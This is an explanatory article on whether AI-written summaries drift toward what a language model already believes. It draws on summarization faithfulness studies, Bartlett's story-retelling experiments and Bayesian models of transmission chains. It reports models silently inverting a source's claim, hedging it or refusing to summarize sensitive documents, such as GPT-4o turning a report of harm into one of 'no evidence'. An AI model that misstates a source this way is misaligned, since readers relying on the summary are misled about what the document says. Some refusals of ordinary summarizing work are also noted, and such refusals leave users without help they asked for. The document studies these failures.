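# Do AI summaries drift toward what the model already believes?

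## What it means for a summary to drift toward prior beliefs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize news articles, research papers and medical notes, and many people read the summary without opening the original. Some of these texts contradict what a model learned in training. The model may then report the content as it stands or shift it toward what training led it to expect. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett saw that kind of shift in people who retold an unfamiliar story. Researchers can test for it in language models too, but they first have to decide how to distinguish a shift from an ordinary mistake.

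Take an invented case. A group of hospitals enrols 3,000 adults with high blood pressure. Half of them cut their salt intake and half eat as before. After five years the low-salt group has had more strokes, and the investigators write that the trial "confirmed" that cutting salt raises the risk of stroke. Most doctors believe the opposite. A user pastes the report into a chatbot and asks for a one-sentence summary, which might come out in any of these ways:

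| Outcome | Summary of the salt trial |
|---|---|
| Claim kept | A five-year trial confirmed that cutting salt raises the risk of stroke. |
| Claim kept, with a separate disclaimer | A five-year trial confirmed that cutting salt raises the risk of stroke. [Note: this contradicts standard medical advice.] |
| Claim omitted | A five-year trial followed 3,000 adults with high blood pressure, half of them on a low-salt diet. |
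| Claim hedged | A five-year trial claims that cutting salt may raise the risk of stroke. |
| Claim replaced | A five-year trial confirmed that cutting salt lowers the risk of stroke. |

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, sort model summaries in a similar way. They accept a summary that keeps the claim, with or without a separate disclaimer, because either way the reader learns what the source asserted. They count hedging and replacement as failures, and call replacement "silent inversion" when the summary states the opposite of the source with no sign of the change. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o received a document asserting that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, and summarized it as a study that had found "no evidence" of harm. The paper also lists four other failures: inserting a verdict such as "debunked", adding a correction after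 a "however", recasting the source as satire or fiction, and refusing the task.

That list has no label for a summary that leaves the claim out. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do count omissions. They put wrong names, places and other details into Wikipedia texts, then checked whether a model's output contained the wrong detail, the original one, both or neither. "Neither" is hard to interpret because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

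### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source says. To see how a summary can be one without the other, suppose the doctors are right that cutting salt prevents strokes. Suppose also that, besides the contrary trial described above, a second, ordinary trial found that it does.

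| | The summary's claim about salt is true | The summary's claim about salt is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Ordinary trial found fewer strokes; summary reports fewer | Contrary trial found more strokes; summary reports more |
| **Unfaithful** | Contrary trial found more strokes; summary reports fewer | Ordinary trial found fewer strokes; summary reports more |

A summary that turns the contrary trial into an ordinary one is unfaithful to its source, even though what it says is true. Li and colleagues give the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary of the essay describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is correct about Confucius but misrepresents the essay, so a teacher who read only the summary would give the student credit for facts the student got wrong.

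A summary drifts toward a model's prior beliefs when it changes a claim from the source to be closer to what the model expected. The changed claim can be true or false, because the model's expectations can be wrong. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, a model from Meta, a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two", in part because its training data was out of date.

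Adding information is a milder matter than changing a claim. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) cites a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was true and useful to a reader but not in the article. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in summaries by BART, a model of that period, and found that 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were false or unverifiable ones. An earlier paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), found that over 90% of the additions in its sample were wrong. It still defended true additions that improve a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. Juncker's title plainly came from training,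 but adding it changed none of the article's claims. Such an addition is unfaithful on a strict reading, but it is not drift in the sense that matters for the salt trial.

### How training bears on each word

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as opposed to what is in its prompt. A knowledge conflict arises when the source contradicts that stored knowledge. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a standard division of knowledge conflicts that also includes conflicts between two texts in the same prompt and conflicts within the model's own memory, which show up when rewording a question changes the model's answer. Conflicts within memory matter here because if a model has no settled answer about salt, its summary has no definite belief to drift toward.

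The conflict plays out one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) separates two such probabilities:

- prior: *p*(next word | request, words so far)
- posterior: *p*(next word | source, request, words so far)

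A model's prior beliefs and its use of the source both come from the same weights. Suppose the summary so far is "Participants who cut their salt had", and the trial report supports "more" as the next word. Without the report, the model might give "fewer" a probability of 90% and "more" 5%. With the report, "more" might rise to 70% and "fewer" fall to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can use the source heavily and still get the finding backwards. The report has made "more" fourteen times as likely, but a model that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities will still write "fewer" one time in four. It then chooses each later word to follow "fewer", so the rest of the sentence will tend to fit the wrong finding. A model that always picks the most probable word would write "more" here.

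A model can expect certain words without holding a related belief about the world. Shi and colleagues also asked models to complete "Better late than" so that the quotation ended in "early", and ordinary decoding produced "never" because the proverb is very common, not because of any belief about punctuality. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed that summarizers favour text that was frequent in training when they are uncertain how to continue. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization*, named a second cause alongside this one, that the model may fail to grasp the gist of the source. These studies tested systems far weaker than current ones, so their error rates don't describe current models. The distinction between the two causes still matters,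 because a model that has misunderstood a report can get it wrong in any direction, not only toward common text.

### Why an error alone does not show drift

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes how Kimi, a Chinese model, misreported a research paper's findings in a summary. That paper said that models in the same family generally have similar styles. Kimi's summary said the similarity was strongest between GPT and Claude, a pair the paper never singled out. Kimi's training may have led it to expect that pair, or it may have added the two most familiar names to make the summary more concrete.

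The usual error categories don't show whether a summary has drifted toward the model's prior beliefs, because they record the kind of error but not its direction. The instructions for judging summaries in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) sort errors into facts from outside the article, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and outright contradictions. A summary that changed "more strokes" to "fewer" would get the same label as one that changed "fewer" to "more".

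At least four explanations compete with drift. The simplest is compression. A summary has to leave something out, and position in the text affects what it omits. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. The differences were small (average similarity of 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, against 0.820 to 0.840 for the end), but a summary could still omit a surprising result just because it appears in the last paragraph of a trial report.

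Genre habits can lead a model to add material or soften it. Maynez and colleagues studied models trained on BBC articles, each paired with the journalist's introductory sentence. Those sentences often contained true information missing from the article, so a model trained on such pairs learns to add things. One system summarized an article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, and called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Nigel Farage led UKIP for years, so "UKIP leader Nigel" was presumably a stock phrase in the training articles. Similarly, a model that habitually writes "suggests" instead of "confirmed" will hedge its summary of every trial, including the salt trial.

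A model may also refuse or soften a summary because its developers trained it to be careful with hateful or dangerous material, regardless of what it expects to be true. The developers may not want this result. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a published OpenAI rule that models should comply with requests to transform sensitive content. A request to summarize a user's own document falls under that rule.

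Random error is the last of the four. Models misread sentences and swap numbers, and some of those errors will match the expected answer by chance.

### The matched comparison

Writing two versions of the salt report can separate these explanations. One version has more strokes in the low-salt group and the other has fewer, but everything else is identical, including the number of patients and where the finding appears in the text. The same model then summarizes both. Compression should drop the finding equally often from each, a cautious house style should hedge each equally, and random slips should distort each at about the same rate. If the model summarizes the version it believes more faithfully than the one it disbelieves, something about the claim itself is causing the difference.

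Zahraei and colleagues built 940 such pairs, and call the difference between the two faithfulness rates the FaithGap. Their paired counts show why the believed version is needed. One small open model, without explicit safety tuning, was faithful to 94.5% of the documents it agreed with and 90.7% of those it disagreed with. Because the model failed on 5.5% of the documents it agreed with, more than half of its 9.3% failures on the others would probably have happened anyway. The informative pairs are those where the model was faithful to only one version, which was the claim it agreed with in 70 pairs and the claim it disagreed with in 35. The effect in this model is small, but it is real, since random error would have split these pairs about evenly and would produce a split this lopsided only about once in a thousand tries.

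Rules about sensitive content are harder to exclude as a cause of unfaithful summaries, because the model also disbelieves most of the claims that trigger them. Researchers can address this by including inoffensive falsehoods, which do not trigger rules such as those against hate speech. Zahraei and colleagues used documents asserting that the Sun orbits the Earth or giving a wrong integral for x³. They also included contested political and scientific questions on which they expected models to hold no firm view.

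The comparison also needs evidence of what the model believes. "Belief" here means a stable answer and implies nothing about an inner life. *Task Matters* (2025) counts a claim as a model's belief only if the model's answers support it under every rewording of the question and reject the alternatives. Even this strict test does not fully rule out that the model is merely agreeing with the questioner.

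A gap in faithfulness does not show which way a summary changed the claim. A refusal widens the gap without leading the reader to think that cutting salt prevents strokes. Hedging moves the claim partway toward the expected finding, and replacing the claim with that finding moves it all the way. Identifying drift therefore requires checking what the model wrote in place of the original claim.

A matched test also doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that sharp conflicts are rare in the documents real search systems retrieve, and that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models go against a text.

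### When the reader wants a correction

Suppose the user is a patient who has read about the contrary trial and asks whether to go back to salty food. The patient wants advice, so the AI should weigh that one trial against everything else known about salt and blood pressure rather than repeat its finding without comment.

A researcher collecting every trial on salt and stroke, by contrast, needs each result reported as the trial found it. If the model turns each contrary result into the expected one, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the trials all agree, and evidence that might have changed medical opinion will be lost before anyone has weighed it. Zahraei and colleagues make the same distinction between requests to report a source and requests for help in deciding what to do. One of their examples of reporting is extracting clinical notes, where a patient's symptoms must be recorded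 even if they make no medical sense.

Many requests fall between the two. Someone who pastes in the trial and asks "what does this mean for me?" wants to know what the investigators found and whether to believe it. A summary that keeps the claim and adds a separate disclaimer answers both questions.

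## How people retell unfamiliar stories

Between 1913 and 1916, at Cambridge, Bartlett asked people to read short texts and write them out again from memory. He published the results in his 1932 book *Remembering*. The best-known results are for a Native American folk tale called "The War of the Ghosts".

In the tale, two young men go down to a river to hunt seals. Five men in a canoe ask them to come upriver and make war on the people there. One young man refuses, because he might die and his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes. During the fight, a warrior says the young man has been shot. The young man hears this and thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts." He feels nothing. He goes home and tells everybody about the battle. When the sun rises, he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

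The tale never explains why the wound doesn't hurt or what the black thing is. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett chose it for that reason, to see what educated English readers would do with a story that lacked the order they were used to. The anthropologist Franz Boas had taken the tale down from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet and smoothed the English, and Bartlett cut phrases such as "blood came out of his anus" before giving the tale to his readers.

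### One person retelling, and a chain of people

Bartlett used the tale in two ways. In repeated reproduction, twenty students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read it twice at normal speed. Each wrote it out about 15 minutes later, then again at growing intervals, in one case ten years later. In serial reproduction, now usually called a transmission chain, Bartlett gave the first person's written version to a second person, the second person's version to a third, and so on.

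People who repeatedly retold the story made their largest changes in the first version, which set the form of the later ones. By the second version, more than half had changed "canoes" to "boats". Seal hunting often became fishing, and the remark about having no arrows dropped out. The place names, Egulac and Kalama, changed and then disappeared.

The story changed further in the chains. In one of them, the first three people kept a black thing that rushed or flew out of the man's mouth. The fourth wrote that "his soul fled black from his mouth", and moved the death from sunrise to sunset. The fifth left out the colour. By the eighth version his spirit "left the world", and in the ninth he just died. The ghosts had also disappeared, although Bartlett had left them in the title to help keep them in the story.

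*Bartlett revisited* directly compared repeated recall by one person with recall passed along a chain of people, using lists of related words instead of a story. People who recalled the same list several times remembered about as many words each time, but recall fell markedly along the chains. A likely reason is that a person who leaves out a word may still remember it next time, while the next person in a chain never sees it.

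### Schemas and rationalization

Bartlett explained the changes with the idea of a schema, by which he meant an active organization of a person's past reactions and experience. He thought people keep only a general impression of a story ("not English", or "like what I read when I was a boy") and a few details that stood out. When they retell it, they use these to build a version that justifies the impression.

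People retelling a story rationalize the parts that make no sense to them. They supply a setting or a reason from their own world until nothing puzzles them. One participant couldn't see how a man could be wounded and feel nothing. This participant first suspected something supernatural, then decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which "made the whole thing more comprehensible". Others took the black thing to be the dying man's breath.

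Some rationalizations developed in stages. A participant would write down the original detail the first time and mention an explanation of it only when talking to Bartlett. In later versions, the explanation replaced the detail. In other cases, such as the change from seals to fishing, people didn't notice that they had changed anything. Bartlett compared the way they connected events to watching a silent film with its captions removed, where viewers supply the missing captions without realizing it.

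### Which changes head toward expectation

Some of Bartlett's examples are weaker evidence of drift than they look. The place names may have vanished only because strange names are hard to remember. The change from "canoes" to "boats" is also doubtful evidence, because a canoe is a boat and the retold story is still correct, only vaguer. Wagoner cites 2004 chain experiments by Mesoudi and Whiten in which people described even everyday events more and more abstractly. The change from hunting seals to fishing is a better example, because fishing is a different activity and more familiar to people in Cambridge.

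Additions are also hard to explain by forgetting, which would only remove details. Bartlett started one chain with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl. One participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, later ones turned it into a tail, and others added whiskers and a ribbon with a bow. The final drawing showed a black cat.

Another way to test for drift is to give the same text to people with different expectations. Bartlett ran chains with Indian and with English participants and found that each group changed the story in its own way. In 1937 Nadel reported something similar for children from two tribes in northern Nigeria. In 2014 Wagoner and Gillespie had pairs of people recall "The War of the Ghosts" together, and several participants said that the young man was himself a ghost. Nobody in Bartlett's data had said this. The researchers suspect the influence of films such as *The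 Sixth Sense*, in which the hero turns out to be dead. They can't prove that, but the tale had stayed essentially the same for ninety years, so the new reading must have come from its readers.

Researchers can also vary the text and keep the readers similar. For *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026) wrote a 758-word story about a high-school student trying to win a science fair, with a plot modelled on Cinderella. They gave it to 31 people and gave the same sentences, shuffled, to another 25. Everyone wrote the story out from memory on five consecutive days. A program then scored how similar any two versions were, based on the events they shared and the order of those events.

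People who had read the shuffled story never saw the ordered one, yet on every day their retellings were closer to the ordered story than to the one they had read. Because both stories contained the same facts at the same length, this is unusually clear evidence that the retellings moved toward the ordered version. People may have worked out a sensible order from clues in the sentences, though, so the result doesn't show that they were drawn to Cinderella in particular. In a further experiment with two equally coherent stories, people's retellings were more stable when the plot was familiar, which suggests that familiarity itself matters.

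### How well the findings held up

Bartlett used no statistics and mostly printed selected retellings in full. He also put little stress on accuracy, because he wanted conditions close to everyday life. As a result, people may simply have been inventing things to make a better story rather than misremembering.

Gauld and Stephenson tested this in 1967. They told participants to write only what they were sure they remembered, "fact for fact", and found few errors. More conscientious participants made fewer. Gauld and Stephenson concluded that most errors come from pressure to produce something complete and coherent, and that their results "to some extent undermine" Bartlett's theory.

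Wagoner points out that their design made errors unlikely. Participants wrote the story down immediately after hearing it, with no 15-minute wait, and the researchers counted only extreme departures from the original as errors. They didn't count a change from "canoes" to "boats", an omission or a wrong place name. In a reply he never published, Bartlett said he had thought literal recall was possible, but only under special conditions.

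In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) settled much of the dispute. They tested people on "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes, after a week, and, for those they could still reach, after six months. Some people had strict instructions and others had loose ones, which made a difference at the first test but not at the second. Both groups remembered less over time, and a growing proportion of what they remembered was seriously distorted. They also added new material after long delays. The distorted proportion may have grown partly because people forgot accurate material, so its growth doesn't by itself show that they kept inventing more.

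Some early experiments contradicted Bartlett, finding that people remember more when tested repeatedly. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the difference mainly to the time between tests.

A more recent experiment separates kinds of change that Bartlett's critics often lumped together as error. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played the tale twice to 114 Harvard students and tested them 12 hours later. They divided it into 42 statements and sorted the changes as follows:

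| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The sound of paddles becomes "noises" |
| Modification | The young man refuses to go in different words with the same meaning |
| Inference | One young man climbs into the canoe, which the tale implies but never states |
| Normalization | The two men go fishing instead of hunting seals |
| Incorrect placement | The warriors are ghosts from the beginning |
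| Importation | The warriors fight with guns |

Only normalization is, by definition, a drift toward what is expected, though adding guns to a war story could also be one, since a modern reader may well expect them. Inference only fills a gap, as when a news summary adds Mr Juncker's title.

The students did poorly at verbatim recall, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use the exact words. Those who slept between hearing the story and the test got an average of 3.09 statements right or nearly so, against 1.91 for those who stayed awake. The group that remembered more also made more inferences to fill gaps, 3.55 against 2.56. The groups did not differ reliably in normalizations, but some kinds of change were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

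One prediction drawn from Bartlett's theory failed. If people best remember whatever fits a schema, then details they have already made more conventional should last better than details they copied unchanged. In 1962, Johnson found that the unchanged details lasted better. Wagoner objects that people may have copied these details correctly because they already fitted a schema, so the result is less damaging to the theory than it looks.

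### Stereotypes and surprising details

Stereotypes can work like schemas. In 1947 Allport and Postman showed a participant a drawing of a subway car in which a white man held a razor. The participant described it to a second person, who described it to a third, and so on. In more than half of the experiments, someone in the chain said that a Black man held the razor. A summary makes a similar error when it reverses a source's claim without saying so.

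In a study Kashima published in 2000, groups of five passed a story about a man and a woman along a chain. Some details matched gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. People early in the chain reproduced the contradictory details better, but toward the end the stereotypical details were reproduced better. An experiment that stopped after one or two people would have suggested that retelling favours unexpected details.

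One possible explanation is that a surprising detail attracts attention at first, but once someone leaves it out, the next person is unlikely to guess it, whereas they can easily guess a stereotypical one. Similarly, in Bayesian models of chains, each person's expectations influence the story again. Kashima's result is about which details survived, though, and losing a detail distorts a story less than reversing it. Bangerter's chains from the same year come closer to rewriting. They began with a scientific description of human reproduction, and as people passed it on, they made the sperm more active and the egg more passive, like a man and a woman in a conventional courtship.

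Other experiments found that some strange ideas survive retelling better than ordinary ones. In 2001 Barrett and Nyhof compared ordinary things, bizarre things, and things that break a basic expectation about what kind of thing they are. To use invented examples, a brown dog is ordinary, a dog dyed blue is bizarre, and a dog that walks through walls breaks an expectation about physical objects. In one experiment, 52 American students passed written descriptions along chains, and the expectation-breaking items survived better than both other kinds. The advantage also appeared when people told the stories aloud, and it lasted for three months.

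In 2006 Norenzayan and colleagues found that, after a week, people remembered material best when it was mostly ordinary with a few counterintuitive ideas, compared with material that was wholly ordinary or full of counterintuitive ideas. They also found that successful Brothers Grimm tales were much more likely to have this mixture than forgotten ones.

Bartlett also noticed that some odd details did not change. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall collect examples of accurate recall from his book, including a woman who remembered two of the tale's proper names after ten years. They argue that Bartlett's summaries, and the textbooks that repeat them, exaggerate how unreliable he thought memory was. On their reading of his theory, people transform unfamiliar material when they can fit it into an existing schema, and otherwise may keep it much as it was.

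That rule risks explaining any result, because someone can always decide afterwards whether a schema existed for a detail. Barrett and Nyhof reduce this risk by using categories that define in advance what counts as strange. Together, the experiments suggest that people are most likely to keep a strange idea when it is easy to state and stands out in an otherwise ordinary story. They are more likely to lose strangeness that comes from missing explanations, unfamiliar names or an order of events they can't follow, and they replace a detail when a familiar substitute is available.

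The ghosts are only an apparent exception, because little in the tale depends on their being ghosts. A ghost breaks a basic expectation about people and so should have survived retelling, but these ghosts paddle canoes, carry arrows and fight like anyone else. A reader could turn them into a clan and the plot would still work. The black thing, a vivid event at the climax, lasted several retellings before someone recognized it as a soul.

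### Memory and a text in view

Bartlett's participants retold the story from memory after 15 minutes, a week or longer, so they had to leave out or reconstruct whatever they had forgotten. A language model normally has the source in its prompt while it writes a summary. If it changes seal hunting to fishing, it has not forgotten the seals as a person might, so something else must explain the change.

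Researchers can also test a model under conditions closer to those of Bartlett's participants. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a simulation in which researchers compressed "The War of the Ghosts" and trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on its own reconstruction of the tale. They then gave it the opening words and let it continue. Its version was distorted toward the model's expectations, more so after this training than before. This task differs from summarization because the model had to produce the story from its weights, without the text in its prompt.

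The human evidence suggests that forgetting is only part of the cause, however. In 1955 Kay had participants recall a text over six sessions, and read them the original again after each attempt so they could hear their mistakes. Their next versions still resembled their own first version. Kay concluded that people do most of their reconstructing when they first take in a text and first retell it. Fritz, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment in *When further learning fails* (2000) and again found very little learning after the first attempt.

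Bartlett's experiments on perception also suggest that expectations can change what people report before memory has had much time to fade. He showed people a picture of a gate beside a sign with nearly illegible writing, for a quarter of a second at most. Eighty percent reported the standard warning against trespassing, and others reported similar warnings, such as "keep off the grass". If people can distort a text to fit their expectations while reading it, a model might do so too, even when the source is in its context.

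Still, the participants in Kay's experiment could not look at the text while they wrote, and Bartlett's viewers had only a glimpse of the sign. A model summarizing one document is more like a person who can look at the text while writing. But when models summarize each other's summaries, each one has only the previous summary, not the original, so a detail that one model drops or changes is as hard to recover as it was in Bartlett's chains.

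## Why repeated retelling can end at the prior

Bartlett thought that stories changed along a chain because each reader pulled them toward the familiar. A mathematical result about language change makes that idea exact. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the speech of the one before. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the end of a long chain depends only on what the learners expected beforehand, not on the starting language. The proof doesn't require the messages to be speech, so it also covers people passing on the result of a medical trial.

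### One reader

Suppose people pass on the finding of the contrary salt trial in handwritten notes. Each person reads a note that says either "more strokes" or "fewer strokes", decides what the trial found, and writes a note for the next person. Each person's prior, the probabilities they hold before reading anything, is 90% for "fewer" and 10% for "more". The handwriting is bad, so people misread one note in twenty as its opposite, and they know this.

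Someone who reads "more strokes" has two possibilities to weigh. Either the note does say "more", or it says "fewer" and the reader has misread it. Bayes' rule combines how likely each finding was beforehand with how likely it was to lead to this reading:

*P*(finding | note as read) = *P*(note as read | finding) × *P*(finding) / *P*(note as read)

For "more", the top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. For "fewer", it is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Dividing each by their sum, 0.14, gives posterior probabilities of 68% for "more" and 32% for "fewer". For someone who reads "fewer strokes", the same calculation gives "more" a probability of 0.6%.

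The reader now has to write down one finding, and Griffiths and Kalish consider two ways of choosing it. A reader who samples picks each finding with a probability equal to its posterior probability, so this reader would write "more" 68% of the time. A reader who maximizes always writes the likelier finding. People often behave like samplers in learning experiments, and a language model that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities looks like a sampler too.

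### A chain of readers

When readers sample, "more strokes" can pass from one person to the next in two ways. The next person may read the note correctly and believe it, or misread it and guess "more" anyway. The total probability is 0.95 × 0.679 + 0.05 × 0.006, or 0.645. The expected finding is much more likely to be passed on at each step, with probability 0.961.

Each person's choice depends only on the last note, so the sequence is a Markov chain. A person writes "more strokes" with probability 0.645 if the last person wrote "more" and 0.039 if the last person wrote "fewer". The difference between these probabilities is 0.605, and the probability that the chain carries "more strokes" after *n* steps is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.605ⁿ. After five steps it is 0.173. Chains that never lost the finding contribute 0.11 of that, and chains that lost it and got it back contribute the rest. As the chain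 grows longer, the probability approaches the prior, 0.10.

It stops there because the switches in each direction cancel out. Suppose 900 of 1,000 chains currently carry "fewer" and 100 carry "more". At the next step, 35.5% of the 100 switch to "fewer" and 3.9% of the 900 switch to "more". That is about 35 chains each way, so the split stays at 900 to 100. Mathematicians call a split that the chain leaves unchanged a stationary distribution.

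The general proof follows the same idea. Suppose one learner's hypothesis *h* already follows the prior. The messages *m* that this learner produces then occur exactly as often as the next learner expects, which is the *P*(*m*) at the bottom of Bayes' rule. The probability that the next learner chooses *h* is therefore

Σ *P*(*h* | *m*) *P*(*m*) = Σ *P*(*m* | *h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where the sums run over all possible messages. The first step is Bayes' rule with *P*(*m*) moved to the other side. The second works because the probabilities of all the messages that *h* could produce add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself, whatever the misreading rate and however many hypotheses there are.

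The chain also has to reach the prior from any starting point. This happens if it can move from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't follow a fixed cycle. Perfect handwriting would break this condition, because everyone would read "more strokes" with certainty and pass it on forever. Misreading gives the prior its influence. Clearer messages slow the process but don't change where it ends. If each note gave the finding twice, and people misread each statement independently, the probability of "more strokes" would be 0.89 after one step and 0.57 after five, but its limit would still be 0.10.

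### Readers who always pick the likelier claim

The result changes when readers always write whichever finding they think is more probable. With a 5% chance of misreading, someone who reads "more strokes" thinks it is 68% likely to be true, so everyone writes down what they read. The finding then flips only when someone misreads the note, which is equally likely in both directions, so the chain ends at 50/50. Any prior for "fewer" between 50% and 95% gives the same result.

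If the misreading rate is 15%, someone who reads "more strokes" must compare 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 for "more" with 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 for "fewer". The expected finding is now likelier whatever the note appears to say, so the first reader writes "fewer", and so does everyone after. Readers start to override the note in this way when the misreading rate passes 10%, the prior probability of the surprising finding.

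| Probability that the chain carries "more strokes" | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers sample, 5% misreading | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Readers sample, 15% misreading | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Readers pick the likelier claim, 5% misreading | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Readers pick the likelier claim, 15% misreading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

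Griffiths and Kalish also allow for messages that fit both hypotheses equally well. A note that leaves out the stroke result would be one, and a maximizing reader who gets it always writes "fewer". If a fifth of the notes were like this and people misread 5% of the others, the chain would end at "fewer" 86% of the time instead of 50%. Omitting a result isn't drift in itself, but it can cause drift in a chain because the next reader fills in what's missing.

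Their "prior" is also broader than belief, covering everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for a learner to adopt, including limits on working memory. A model's tendency to use common phrases would count too. So if a chain of summaries ends at cautious, conventional wording, that may reflect the model's usual style rather than what it believes about salt.

### Numbers instead of claims

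Many findings are quantities, and a retelling can shift a number without reversing it. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, worked out this case for chains like Bartlett's. They assumed that both the prior and the noise follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average result of one retelling is then

λ × current value + (1 − λ) × prior mean, where λ = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

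Each retelling keeps a fraction λ of the distance from the prior mean. Suppose people expect a low-salt diet to lower blood pressure by 10 points, a report gives 30, and the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance. Then λ is 0.8, and the average reported fall goes from 30 to 26 after one retelling, 22.8 after two, and about 16.6 after five. With no noise, λ is 1 and the average stays at 30.

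The average here ends at the prior mean whether people sample or take their best estimate, and only the spread around it differs. Xu and Griffiths also point out that the pull toward the prior makes memory more accurate on average, since an extreme value someone has only glimpsed is quite likely to be a mistake. That helps a person who wants to know the true value, but not someone who has to report what a particular document says.

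Researchers tested the theory with drawings of fish. Two groups of students first learned the typical width of fish from a fish farm, which was 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it. The next student saw the adjusted fish and did the same. Both groups started from the same spread of widths, and their first students produced averages of 4.22 and 4.21 cm. By the eighteenth student, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The groups had separated in the direction of their training, as the theory predicts.

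But both averages were lower than the widths the students had learned. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrower, so they ran chains with untrained students, whose answers settled at 3.54 cm. Xu and Griffiths concluded that the trained students had combined this expectation with what they had learned. That can explain the second group's average, but the first group ended at 3.20 cm, below both its training and the untrained average, so something else must have lowered its answers.

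### Using chains to measure a model's prior

If long chains end at the prior, researchers can run a chain to find a model's prior. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) did this in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*. BERT is an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. They blanked out a random word in a sentence, let BERT replace it, and repeated this many thousands of times. Words appeared in the resulting sentences about as often as in BERT's training text.

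The researchers also had trouble meeting the requirement that a chain be able to reach any sentence. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", changing one word at a time would hardly ever remove the name, because any two of its words made the third so likely. Some chains repeated a single sentence for thousands of rounds, until they added a small chance of restarting from blanks.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4, a chat model. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. GPT-4's weights never changed, so each answer could influence the next only through the prompt.

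The chains for lifespans settled after about two steps, and the chains for film takings after about eleven. The most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. The distributions differed for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, because people overestimate how long pharaohs ruled and GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

Matching people doesn't prove that the chains had found GPT-4's prior, so the researchers tested whether the result could predict GPT-4's other answers. They asked GPT-4 how strongly various proteins switch genes on or off and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian reasoner. When the reasoner used the prior from the chains, the correlation was 0.86 for switching on and 0.79 for switching off. With a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72, though the typical error for switching off was slightly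 smaller than with the chains' prior. The chains' prior was useful for predicting GPT-4's answers, but on this test it wasn't much better than a flat prior.

In another of their tasks, which led to a dispute, they told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more flips. A program then simulated ten flips using the predicted proportion as the chance of heads, and the new count started the next round. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they had with people. If these results reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior would be that most coins almost always land on the same side.

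Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. If a model has no expectation about coins and simply repeats the proportion it sees, seven heads out of ten becomes 70 out of 100. The program's random flips then move the proportion up or down at each step. Eventually a set of ten flips comes up all heads or all tails, and after that the proportion can't change. The procedure itself drives the chains to the extremes, and researchers could mistake the result for a prior.

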